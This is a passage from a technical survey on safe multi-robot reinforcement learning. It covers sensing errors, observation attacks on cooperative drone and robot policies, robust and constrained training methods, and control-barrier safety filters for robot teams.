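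If the drones met exactly head-on and their sensing errors were independent at each step, they would disagree half the time, and the chance of five disagreements in a row would be about 3%. Independent noise that starts a run of disagreements therefore usually ends it too, but a constant bias can keep it going.

The hand-made rule also works if only one drone has detected the other, because that drone makes half of the remaining correction at every step and so completes about 94% of the full correction in four steps. A trained policy does not have this property built in. If joint training has made it depend on the partner turning away in time, the drone may leave too little room when the partner's camera has missed it.

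Robots can hold different beliefs without harm as long as their choices remain compatible. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (2024) calls two robots action-consistent if they select the same joint action, whatever each believes. Many methods instead assume that the robots' beliefs agree. For example, *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* (2022) allows for uncertain positions, but when robots don't communicate, it assumes that one robot's average estimate of another's position equals that other robot's estimate of its own position.

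Attackers can exploit disagreement between teammates' perceptions. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, generated disturbances that make teammates perceive their surroundings inconsistently. The attacks were effective across 22 simulated environments without access to the policy's weights.

### Errors that spread and errors in common

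Communication can tell a robot about neighbours it cannot see, but it also passes on their errors. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes graph neural networks in which each robot combines its neighbours' messages and builds its next message from the result. After two rounds of messages, an error reaches robots two links away, which may have no sensor reading of their own to check it against.

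How the network combines messages affects how much of one robot's error reaches the others. Suppose, ignoring the learned weights, that robots in a line each average their own value with those of their two neighbours. A 60 cm error at one robot then shifts each neighbour's value by 20 cm after one round, and the values two robots away by about 7 cm after the second. If the network adds the messages instead, the full 60 cm reaches the neighbours after one round and the robots two away after the second.

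Repeated messages can also make a robot overconfident. *Distributed Consistent Multi-Robot Semantic Localization and Mapping* (2020) analyses what happens when robots count the same measurement several times. If a reading with a standard deviation of 5 cm reaches a robot by four routes and the robot treats the copies as independent, it computes an uncertainty of only 2.5 cm. The reading is no more accurate, and if it is wrong, the robot gives it too much weight.

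Some errors are common to the team from the start. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) lists shared maps, shared models, atmospheric disturbances and earlier messages as reasons not to treat robots' errors as independent. For two robots whose errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the error in their relative position along one axis has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_i - e_j) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

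If each robot's position error has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 5$ cm, the difference between two robots' errors has a standard deviation of 7.1 cm when the errors are independent, but only 2.2 cm when their correlation is $\rho = 0.9$. Correlation can therefore make collisions between robots less likely, at least if the robots compute distances from positions with the same shift.

Correlation between the drones' errors is much more harmful when the errors are missed detections. Suppose two approaching drones each have a 1% chance of missing the other. If the misses are independent, neither drone detects the other in one encounter in 10,000. If both run the same perception network and fail under the same lighting, it could be as many as one in 100.

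### Experiments on undefended policies

The earliest research on disturbed observations in cooperative teams used the video game StarCraft II. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked one member of a five-member team. They trained a second policy to find which of that member's actions would hurt the team most, then altered the member's observation until it chose those actions. The changes added up to 8.3 on average over 96 inputs, each ranging from −1 to 1. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%.

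The team won only 3.4% of its games when that member acted at random, which makes the result less surprising. The attack revealed how much the team depended on every member, as well as the network's sensitivity to its inputs.

Ordinary noise has since proved harmful in robot navigation too. The safety rate of Choi and colleagues' payload drones fell by almost a third with the noisiest range finders. Lost messages also lowered it. In simulated teams of five, the safety rate dropped from 76.2% to 72.4% when 2% of messages were lost and to 61.4% when 5% were lost. If losses are independent, a 5% loss rate affects at least one of the five drones in 23% of steps.

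How dangerous a given amount of noise is depends on the controller. *RVC-NMPC* (2025), a drone controller that uses optimisation instead of a trained policy, still worked in simulation with noise of 1 m on other drones' positions and 2 m/s on their velocities, though the drones had a radius of 25 cm. Its task differs too much from that of the payload drones for a direct comparison.

In the experiments by Zongo's group, delivery drones adjust their speed on fixed, crossing routes and broadcast their GPS positions to each other. A false GPS signal can therefore corrupt a drone's own position and the positions of all its neighbours at once. The group counted a near-collision whenever two drones came within 100 m of each other.

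Zongo and colleagues replaced the true observation with a chosen false one with some probability at each step. Near-collisions stayed close to zero up to a probability of 25%, then rose steeply to about 18 per episode at 95%. Zongo and Wei instead disturbed every observation and varied the strength of the disturbance. With about 65 drones per episode, an undefended policy had 0.02 near-collisions per episode without disturbance, 0.19 at a quarter of full strength (up to 15 m per coordinate) and 0.67 at full strength.

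The limits on position and speed errors were the same in both experiments, so they don't explain the gap between 18 and 0.67. The experiments differed in two other ways. The first also falsified headings by up to 5 degrees, and it used the false observation that the critic rated lowest, while the second used errors meant to make danger look harmless. Neither experiment separates the effects of these two differences.

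### What chosen disturbances reveal about ordinary noise

Small input errors change a network's output roughly in proportion to their size. Let $g_i$ be the sensitivity of one output to input $i$, and suppose each of the $n$ inputs has an error of size $\varepsilon$. If the signs of the errors are random, the typical change in the output is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. An attacker can choose the signs so that the effects add up to $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, which is up to $\sqrt n$ times as large, or almost ten times for the 96 inputs in the StarCraft study.

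*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) compares random disturbances with deliberately chosen ones of the same maximum size. It tests four algorithms that train policies under a limit on safety cost. In the task, six policies control a simulated robot hand that turns an object. The table gives the average safety cost per episode when a disturbance of at most 0.06 per input affected three of the six policies.

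| Algorithm | No disturbance | Random | Chosen to raise the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |

Random noise barely affected the two safest policies, but they were vulnerable to deliberately chosen errors. The other two were harmed as much by random noise as by the attack, so a policy can't be assumed to tolerate random noise. The spread between runs was large (about 42 to 46 points for the disturbed MACPO policy), and the tests used a robot hand, which differs greatly from a team of drones.

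The MAPPO-Lag policies earned a reward of 626.6 under attack, slightly more than the 618.7 they earned undisturbed, so an operator who watched only task performance would not have noticed anything wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the added cost that grows with the square of the number of disturbed policies but only linearly with the size of the disturbance. The measured cost for MAPPO-Lag grew more slowly, from 8.3 with one disturbed policy to 21.4 with three, which is a factor of 2.6 compared with nine for the bound. Larger disturbances did not always do more harm.

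A successful attack proves that a harmful error exists within the size limit, but it does not show how likely a sensor is to produce that error. Some attacks use inputs that no sensor would produce. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), for example, robots observe a grid of zeros and ones, and the attacker may change the entries to values in between. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) calls observation attacks on teams highly impractical because they require access to the policy's network and complete control of what the robots observe.

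A failed attack also doesn't prove that a policy is safe, because the search may have missed the worst error and ordinary faults can fall outside the attack's limit. For example, missing a neighbour changes the observation much more than shifting a few inputs by 0.06. Zongo and colleagues leave out delays and lost messages, and they redraw the corruption independently at each step. They note that a real attacker would more likely shift a GPS position slowly and smoothly to keep the false motion plausible.

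Successful flights on real drones often don't settle the question either. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), a motion-capture system replaced the on-board sensors and tracked the drones 100 times a second, and Choi and colleagues used a central computer to estimate their drones' states. Such flights test the real dynamics, but with much better perception than the drones would have on their own.

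## Training for robustness and what it can promise

If a policy fails because it was never trained with a weak battery or a shifted GPS position, the obvious remedy is to add those conditions to its training. How much this helps depends on whether training optimises average performance across all simulated conditions or performance in the worst one, and on whether it sets a limit on collisions or only penalises them.

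### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation replaces the single training simulator with a whole family. An engineer lists the quantities that may differ on the real robots, such as mass, motor strength, motor lag and friction, and gives each a range. At the start of every training episode, the program draws a value for each quantity, usually uniformly, and keeps it until the episode ends. The policy does not receive these values as input. With $\xi$ for the drawn values, $p$ for their distribution and $J(\pi,\xi)$ for the expected reward of team policy $\pi$ under them, training maximises

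$$\mathbb E_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

For a 36 g drone, training might use masses from 32 to 40 g, so a real drone of 39 g would resemble many of the training drones. The training objective does not measure how well the policy flies a 45 g drone. The policy may still cope with one, but the training provides no evidence that it will. The range also excludes effects that the simulator omits. For example, no choice of mass and motor strength reproduces the downwash from a neighbour that crosses overhead for half a second.

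Very wide ranges have a drawback. The two drones in the earlier braking example need 2.3 m to stop, but 4.6 m if they brake only half as hard. A policy without memory can't distinguish these cases, so it either always keeps the longer distance or crashes when braking is weak. A policy with memory can infer the braking rate from earlier manoeuvres.

Training may also leave a controller unprepared for some combinations of values, even when each value lies within its own range. If the program draws four quantities independently, only one episode in 10,000 has all four in their worst tenth. In a team, it also matters whether each robot gets its own draw. If all eight drones in an episode share one mass, the team never practises with one heavy drone among seven normal ones, which is more likely in reality. With separate draws, 57% of episodes include at least one drone from the heaviest tenth.

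In *Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained three simulated cars to cross a junction while two others ran the red light, then tested them with the two offending cars driving at a wider range of speeds. (This is a different Zhang from the one who developed DGPPO.) The offending cars drove at 9 to 11 m/s in training and at 7.5 to 12.5 m/s in testing, so the training range covered only 40% of the test range. The tests also falsified the cars' positions, so the effect of the new speeds can't be separated from the effect of the false positions.

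Randomisation has had mixed results on real robots. It was one of the techniques that brought the behaviour of *E2E-Fly*'s single drone close to its simulation. Pasumarti and colleagues also used it to train their racing drones, but the drones still collided in reality.

### What an average hides

If a randomised team policy collides in 1% of simulated runs, its collision rate could be 1% at every mass, or it could be 10% in the heaviest tenth of the range and zero elsewhere, since $0.1 \times 10\% = 1\%$.

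The difference between the two cases matters to the robots' owner because a robot's mass doesn't change from flight to flight. A team in the heaviest tenth has a 96% chance of at least one collision in 30 flights, compared with 26% if every team had a 1% risk per flight.

Training on the average can favour the uneven policy over one that collides in 1.5% of runs at every mass. If the two are otherwise equal, the uneven policy has a lower average collision rate (1% against 1.5%) but a much higher worst-case rate (10% against 1.5%). Testing on the average has the same weakness. If a hundred test runs are spread over the range, about ten fall in the heaviest tenth, and with a 10% collision rate there, all ten end safely about a third of the time. Reporting the collision rate separately for each part of the range takes no extra work, though the worst part then needs more runs.

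### Robust Markov games

A robust Markov game replaces the average with the worst case. It starts from the nominal transition probabilities $P^0$ and an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ of alternatives, and for a team with a shared reward the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. A common choice for $\mathcal U$ contains every $P$ whose total variation distance from $P^0$ is at most $\sigma$ in each state and for each joint action. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With $\sigma=0.1$, an imagined adversary may move 10% of the probability from good outcomes to bad ones, so a pass between two drones that succeeds 99% of the time in the simulator succeeds only 89% of the time in the worst case.

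The adversary picks the worst case separately for each state and action, so the uncertainty set includes models in which a drone is heavy while braking and light while climbing. Guarding against these cases makes the policy more cautious than it would need to be if the mass were wrong but constant. The worst case is still measured by expected reward, so a policy with a good worst-case value can crash in some runs.

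Solving such a game can take an enormous amount of data. If each robot has five actions, four robots have 625 joint actions and ten have 9.8 million. A method that must try every joint action in every state therefore needs exponentially more data as the team grows. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) lists several earlier bounds of this kind. One result from 2024 replaced the product of the action counts with their sum, which for ten robots is 50 instead of 9.8 million. But the bound still grew with the number of states, which is infinite for robots with continuous positions.

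Gai and Shi remove both obstacles under a structural assumption. Each robot $i$ has a known list of $d$ features $\phi_i(s,a_i)$, which describe the state and its own action only. Averaged over what the other robots do, the nominal transition probabilities must be linear in these features:

$$\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[P^0(\cdot\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\big] = \phi_i(s,a_i)^{\top}\mu_i^{\pi_{-i}} .$$

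The uncertainty set is then a ball around this average, so a robot never has to tell the joint actions of its teammates apart. The alternatives inside the ball need not be linear. If a simulator can start from any chosen state, the number of samples that suffices is of the order

$$\frac{H^9 d^3}{\varepsilon^4},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Neither the number of states nor the number of joint actions appears in it.

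The result shows how the number of samples scales, but the number itself is still impractically large. With 50 steps, ten features and an error $\varepsilon$ of one reward point, the expression gives about $2\times10^{18}$ samples, which would take 62 years at a billion samples a second. This is an upper bound, so fewer samples may be enough. The feature count $d$ can also bring back the exponential growth with team size that the formula seems to avoid. For a finite problem with no special structure, $d$ is the number of states times the number of actions per robot, and four robots on a grid of 64 cells already have about 17 million joint positions.

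The guarantee's use of total variation also matters for robots, because total variation is a poor measure of small displacements. If a deterministic simulator predicts one position and the drone arrives 1 cm away, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value, because the two outcomes don't overlap. Even if the simulator adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm along the same axis, the distance is still 0.38.

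The solution is also only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint plan, possibly with shared random choices, from which no robot can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deciding in advance to act differently on its own. Such a plan can still be bad for the team. For example, if two robots have to carry a load together, neither gains by moving alone, so it is an equilibrium for both to stand still forever.

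### Training against false observations

For measurement errors, the worst case concerns the policy's observations. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* tests how much training can help. Four robots, each running a copy of the same network, cross an eight-by-eight grid in which a tenth of the cells are obstacles. Each robot observes the 25 cells around it in three layers, which show obstacles, other robots and a hint towards its goal. The score is the share of robots that reach their goals within 64 steps.

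The training starts with an ordinary PPO policy and keeps a frozen copy of it. In about 30% of the training samples, the program then replaces the true observation with one that misleads the frozen copy, changing each entry by at most 0.15. An attacker that adapted along with the policy worked badly, because the policy soon stopped exploring. A second ingredient penalises the policy if its action probabilities change under small input errors:

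$$R(\theta)=\mathbb E_{o}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.15} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid o)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are equal. A search in five small steps approximates the maximum. A similar term that takes less computation covers random errors. Finally, *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack, which is usually not the one with the highest ordinary reward.

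The last stage adds a training term based on randomised smoothing. Smoothing adds random noise to an observation many times, runs the policy on each noisy copy and takes the most frequent action. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and the policy chooses that action with probability $p_A$, no input error of Euclidean length below $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The training term increases this bound.

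| Training | No disturbance | Average of 21 disturbances | Worst of the 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial training | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Adversarial training, then the smoothing term | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |
| Smoothed copy trained on the second policy's runs | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% |

Training recovered most of the loss with almost no reduction in undisturbed performance. The policy in the bottom row performed poorly despite having the largest certified radius, because it had learned from situations its teacher visited and its own actions then led it into different ones.

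The worst cases in the table are only the worst that the attacks found. A single-step attack of size 0.20 reduced the ordinary policy to 2.5%, whereas a supposedly stronger ten-step attack of the same size, with five restarts, left it at 72.5%. The ten-step attack evidently missed errors that the single-step attack found, and it may have missed some against the trained policies too.

The certificate is much weaker than the measured results. An observation has 75 entries, so an error of 0.20 in each has a Euclidean length of $0.20\sqrt{75}\approx1.7$. The average certified radius of the best policy was 0.141, which covers an error of 0.016 per entry. The certificate also applies only when the policy votes over noisy copies of the observation. Voting cut success without disturbances to about 65%, so the deployed policy doesn't vote and has no certificate. The study also counts goals reached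 rather than collisions, so a robot that freezes lowers the score even if it hits nothing.

### SR-MAPPO

The junction experiment described above used SR-MAPPO, which combines robust training with a safety filter. Its cars know their own state exactly but may receive wrong positions and speeds for other vehicles. Training uses no false observations. Instead, each car has a second critic $\underline Q$, which estimates the lowest reward that could follow if errors in the observation misled the policy. The policy update adds a multiple of this estimate to the usual advantage. It also includes a penalty on changes in the action probabilities like the one in the path-finding study, here weighted by

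$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_{a}\underline Q(s,a).$$

The weight is large where the worst action would lead to a much worse outcome than the usual action, such as just before a junction, and small on an empty road. The policy therefore becomes steady where a wrong action would have serious consequences, but may stay sensitive elsewhere.

The filter removes actions that fail a barrier condition, with a margin for the largest expected sensing error, and orders an emergency stop if no actions remain. Zhang and colleagues compared three versions in CARLA, a driving simulator. The random errors were up to 2 m. The lasting errors were up to about 11 m, with speed errors up to about 5.5 m/s. Each figure gives the share of 50 test episodes that had no collision.

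| Test | Ordinary training, filter without margin | Ordinary training, filter with margin | Robust training, filter with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, random errors | 88% | 68% | 84% |
| Junction, all vehicles misplaced for a time | 68% | 64% | 86% |
| Junction, some vehicles misplaced throughout | 64% | 74% | 88% |
| Motorway, random errors | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Motorway, all vehicles misplaced for a time | 88% | 100% | 100% |
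| Motorway, some vehicles misplaced throughout | 72% | 100% | 100% |

On the motorway, the filter's margin was enough to handle lasting errors, so robust training had little left to improve. At the junction, the margin alone helped in one test and hurt in two, while robust training added 14 to 22 percentage points. The difference between 88% and 84% in the first row is two episodes, so it means little. No version used robust training without the margin, so it is unclear whether the training would have done as well on its own.

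A controller that has no collisions in 50 episodes could have a true collision rate of almost 6%. At the junction, the best version still collided in 12 to 16% of episodes, even with a filter whose formulas allow for bounded errors.

### Limits on expected cost

The methods so far treat a collision as a loss of reward. Constrained training counts it separately. In a constrained Markov decision process, every step yields a reward $r$ and a cost $c\ge0$, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the problem is

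$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le b ,$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the expected discounted sums of rewards and costs. The constraint is the average-cost guarantee introduced earlier.

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extended this to teams in which each robot has its own costs and limits, and proposed two algorithms.

The simpler one, MAPPO-Lagrangian (the MAPPO-Lag of the robot-hand experiments above), puts a price $\lambda$ on cost. Multi-agent PPO then runs as before, with the advantage $A_R-\lambda A_C$ in place of the reward advantage alone. The price follows the measured cost. In its basic form, which Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, give as the template for such methods, the update is

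$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-b)\big).$$

The collision penalty increases when there are too many collisions and decreases when there are very few, so nobody has to guess the right value in advance, the way Batra and colleagues did when they set theirs at five points.

The other algorithm, MACPO, updates the robots one after another in random order. Each looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that keep its predicted cost within the limit and stay close to its current policy. The reasoning rests on a bound for the cost of robot $i$ when the team changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$:

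$$J_C^i(\pi')\le J_C^i(\pi)+L^i(\pi'_i)+\nu\sum_{h}D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_h,\pi'_h),\qquad \nu=\frac{4\gamma\,\max|A_C^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$L^i$ is the change in cost predicted from the robot's own new policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest divergence in any state. If the right-hand side stays below the limit, so does the true cost. Gu and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind never lower the reward and keep the expected cost within its limit at every iteration.

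Those exact updates are too small for practical training. For $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, $\nu$ is 39,600. With 0.1 to spare in the cost budget and no predicted change in cost, the divergences may total only 0.0000025, enough to move one 50% action probability by about a tenth of a percentage point. The practical version of MACPO therefore limits the average divergence over sampled states, uses a linear approximation of the cost, and takes a cost-reducing step whenever it finds no permitted update, but the theorem does not cover this version. MAPPO-Lagrangian departs even further from the theorem and, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), does not guarantee hard constraints.

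Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose limbs had separate policies, including a pair of arms that put a peg in a hole. Both algorithms started from unsafe policies and reduced the measured unsafe behavior to zero or nearly zero. Ordinary multi-agent PPO kept violating the safety limits.

Zheng and colleagues got much worse results from the same two algorithms when three robots had to push one package around an obstacle. The package touched nothing in 33% of runs with MAPPO-Lagrangian and 9% with MACPO, compared with 10% for unconstrained multi-agent PPO. MACPO never reached the goal. MAPPO-Lagrangian reached it without contact in 7.0% of runs, slightly less often than the unconstrained policy (8.8%). These results come from simulation without model error.

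The paper's explanation is that a shared cost penalises every robot equally. If one robot should push sideways while the other two carry on, an equal penalty discourages all three from moving, so the package stops. SafeDiSTL differentiates the run's safety margin with respect to each robot's action and divides the penalty in proportion to the size of these sensitivities, so sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1 give shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. This increased the share of runs without contact to 82%, and the share that also reached the goal to 36%. With three obstacles, these figures fell to 17% and 3.5%. The method needs a simulator that supplies derivatives. It also uses only the size of a robot's influence, so a robot that steers the package away from the obstacle can be penalised as much as one that steers towards it.

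### Why expected cost says little about a single run

Suppose a constraint limits the number of unsafe time steps to an average of one per run. A team meets this limit if it is unsafe for one step in every run, but also if it is safe in 99 runs and unsafe for 100 steps in the hundredth.

If the cost counts collisions, a small limit on its expected value also bounds the probability of a collision. An expected 0.01 collisions per run means that at most 1% of runs contain one. This bound no longer holds if the cost is discounted. At $\gamma=0.99$, a crash at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the cost, so a team that crashes at that step in every run still satisfies a limit of 0.01.

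The expectation also covers only the simulator's own dynamics and observations, which is why the attacks on the robot hand could raise MAPPO-Lag's cost from zero.

The natural response is to set $b=0$, which in theory permits no violation in any run that can occur. In practice, $\lambda$ can then never fall, because the measured cost is never negative. With $\eta=10$ and a policy that still collides in 1% of runs, $\lambda$ grows by 0.1 per iteration and reaches 1,000 after 10,000 iterations. With a limit of 0.02, it would instead fall by 0.1 per iteration. A batch of 100 runs contains a collision about 63% of the time, and once $\lambda$ reaches 1,000, each collision moves the network 1,000 times as strongly as a reward of the same size. Updates therefore differ sharply between batches with and without collisions, and performance on the task can collapse.

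Def-MARL, the algorithm that Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, developed for this setting, avoids the multiplier. Let $G(\pi)$ be the total task cost, which the team wants to keep low, and $v(\pi)$ the largest violation at any moment, positive if the team is ever unsafe. Def-MARL solves

$$\min_z\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\ \max\{v(\pi),\ G(\pi)-z\}\le0 .$$

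The number $z$ is a budget for the task. During training, the policy learns to behave well for many values of $z$. During execution, the robots search for the smallest value that their learned safety estimates still allow. Because $z$ is subtracted, a large $z$ doesn't magnify the training signal the way a large $\lambda$ does.

In eight simulated tasks, Def-MARL was as safe as the most cautious alternatives and did the task as well as the most aggressive ones, with the same settings throughout. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, DGPPO had smoother training curves than a Lagrangian baseline. Def-MARL's formulation assumes deterministic dynamics and limits the largest violation, so an exact solution would be safe in every run from the given start. However, the networks only approximate that solution, and its safety guarantee, like DGPPO's certificate, holds only for the dynamics used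 in training.

### The case for training

These methods are attractive mainly because they need no hand-made barrier function and no equations of motion. Zhang and colleagues argue that building a valid safety filter takes expertise even for one robot, and more for a team, and that methods that construct filters automatically scale poorly. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about single robots with many joints, but stress that soft constraints give safety only in expectation.

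Training also shapes behaviour over the whole task. A filter that corrects one action at a time can make two robots block each other at a doorway, because it handles avoiding the collision separately from getting through. A trained team can learn to let one robot go first. In one of the Def-MARL experiments, two real Crazyflie drones had to keep a moving target in view, and they learned to divide the work, with each drone watching the target when it was on that drone's side. The drones completed their tasks without a safety violation. Controllers that planned by optimising over a model either got stuck or behaved unsafely on the same tasks.

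Training for robustness still requires someone to build the simulator and choose the ranges, so the phrase "no hand-made model" is only partly accurate. A team can use both training and filtering. In the SR-MAPPO tests at the junction, the filter with a margin worked much better when the policy behind it had also been trained for robustness.

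## Safety filters for teams whose dynamics are known

A safety filter checks each action just before the robot carries it out and corrects any that breaks the barrier condition, whereas robust training changes what the policy tends to do. The filter needs a model of how the robots move, and most filters treat this model as exact and the reported positions as correct. Under these assumptions, a filter can reliably keep two robots apart, but keeping three or more apart is much harder.

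### The nearest safe action

In any given state, the barrier condition $\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)$ permits some actions and excludes others. In most robot models the action enters the equations of motion linearly, so the condition becomes a linear inequality $g^\top u\ge b$, in which $g$ and $b$ depend only on the state. With one inequality for each pair of robots, the filter solves

$$\min_{u\in\mathcal U}\ \|u-u_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_c^\top u\ge b_c\ \text{ for every constraint } c .$$

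Here $u_\pi$ is the joint action the policy proposes, and $\mathcal U$ is the set of actions the motors can produce. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is called a quadratic program, and a computer can solve a small one in milliseconds.

Suppose the policy outputs a forward acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and a sideways acceleration of 0.3 m/s² for a drone, while the constraint requires braking at 0.2 m/s² or more. The filter replaces the forward acceleration with braking at 0.2 m/s² and keeps the sideways acceleration. If the policy had output braking at 0.4 m/s², the filter would have changed nothing.

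Engineers build the filter before training starts, so it can protect the robots during and after training, an advantage that Garg and colleagues stress. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) developed real-time programs of this kind for whole teams. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that outside researchers operate remotely, where ten small robots swapped places with such a filter running. Wang's group also tested one on five quadrotors in *Safe Certificate-Based Maneuvers for Teams of Quadrotors Using Differential Flatness* (2017).

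### The braking barrier

Let $d$ be the distance between two robots, $D$ the minimum distance and $w$ their closing speed. Let $a$ be their relative braking, the rate at which the two together can reduce $w$. Stopping the approach takes a distance of $w^2/(2a)$, which has to fit into the spare distance $d-D$. This gives

$$w\le\sqrt{2a(d-D)},\qquad\text{or}\qquad h=\sqrt{2a(d-D)}-w\ \ge 0 .$$

This is the earlier braking barrier expressed in units of speed, with one number for both robots' braking. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) builds barriers for robots with different acceleration limits and tests them on one Magellan Pro and three Khepera III ground robots.

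With $d=1.5$ m, $D=0.5$ m and $a=1.0$ m/s², the limit on approach speed is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ m/s. An approach at 1.3 m/s is therefore safe, with a margin of $h\approx0.11$ m/s.

The filter may still have to intervene, because the barrier condition also limits how fast $h$ falls. With $\alpha(h)=\gamma h^3$, a common choice, a head-on approach requires a relative braking of at least

$$\frac{a\,w}{\sqrt{2a(d-D)}}-\gamma h^3 .$$

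In the example, with $\gamma=1$, this is 0.92 m/s², nearly all of the 1.0 m/s² available. If the robots were 3 m apart at the same closing speed, the expression would be negative and the policy could speed them up. The filter requires braking once they are within about 2.8 m of each other. A larger $\gamma$ lets the robots brake later and harder.

Inside the safe set, $w$ never exceeds the square root, so the required braking never exceeds $a$. A single pair of robots therefore always has a permitted action. If the robots also move sideways relative to each other, they need less braking because that motion carries them past each other.

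### Cooperative and uncooperative neighbours

Suppose each robot in the example can brake at up to 0.5 m/s². If both policies want to keep a constant speed, the quadratic program makes each robot brake at 0.46 m/s². But solving this joint program requires the proposed actions of both policies, so the robots need a central computer or constant communication.

A fixed division of the braking avoids this. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) follows Wang's group in dividing the required braking in proportion to each robot's braking strength. If one robot can brake at 2 m/s² and the other at 1 m/s², the first does two thirds of the braking and the second does one third. Each robot then solves its own small optimization problem and needs to know only its neighbour's position, velocity and braking strength.

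Fixed shares can rule out good solutions. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one drone flies at 1 m/s towards a second drone that hovers 80 cm ahead, and a person stands 1.1 m beyond the second drone. Both drones can accelerate at 2 m/s². The shares require the hovering drone to accelerate away from the first drone at 0.5 m/s² and away from the person at 0.3 m/s², but it can't do both because they are on opposite sides of it. If the first drone braked at 1.4 m/s² instead of its share of 0.5 m/s², the hovering drone could back away from the person.

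A neighbour may also do nothing to help avoid a collision. Garg and colleagues list three assumptions that designers make about other robots: they avoid the collision too, keep their velocity, or give chase. In the running example, the closing speed can reach 1.41 m/s if the neighbour cooperates. If the neighbour keeps its velocity, only one robot brakes, so $a$ falls to 0.5 m/s² and the limit to 1.0 m/s. If the neighbour can accelerate towards the robot at 0.5 m/s², both $a$ and the limit fall to zero.

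Worst-case assumptions therefore need a lot of space. A drone in the study by Wu and colleagues can brake at 1 m/s², must stay about a metre from people and has to allow for a person who accelerates towards it at 0.5 m/s². At a closing speed of 2.3 m/s, it has to take the person into account from 6.34 m away. (As before, weak brakes or wrong position readings can make these limits too generous.)

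### Why safe pairs do not make a safe team

Three robots in a row must stay 50 cm apart, and each can accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² along each axis. The middle one stands still, while the outer two are 55 cm away from it on either side and approach at 0.3 m/s. The closing-speed limit between the middle robot and each outer robot is $\sqrt{2\times1.0\times0.05}\approx0.32$ m/s, so both pairs are safe. The outer robots are 1.1 m apart and close at 0.6 m/s, well below their limit of 1.1 m/s.

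All three barriers are positive, but the robots cannot stay far enough apart. Even at full braking, each outer robot needs 9 cm to stop and has only 5 cm to spare. After 0.6 seconds, the outer two are at most 92 cm apart, so if the middle robot is still between them, it is within 46 cm of one of them along the row. Swerving does not help enough, because each robot can move at most 9 cm sideways in that time, so the closer pair is still at most 49.4 cm apart.

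The mistake is counting the middle robot's braking twice. The barrier for the left pair relies on the middle robot accelerating right at full strength, while the barrier for the right pair relies on it accelerating left at full strength. Wu and colleagues prove that states with this conflict exist for any acceleration limit and any minimum distance, and that no filter can keep the robots safe once they are in one.

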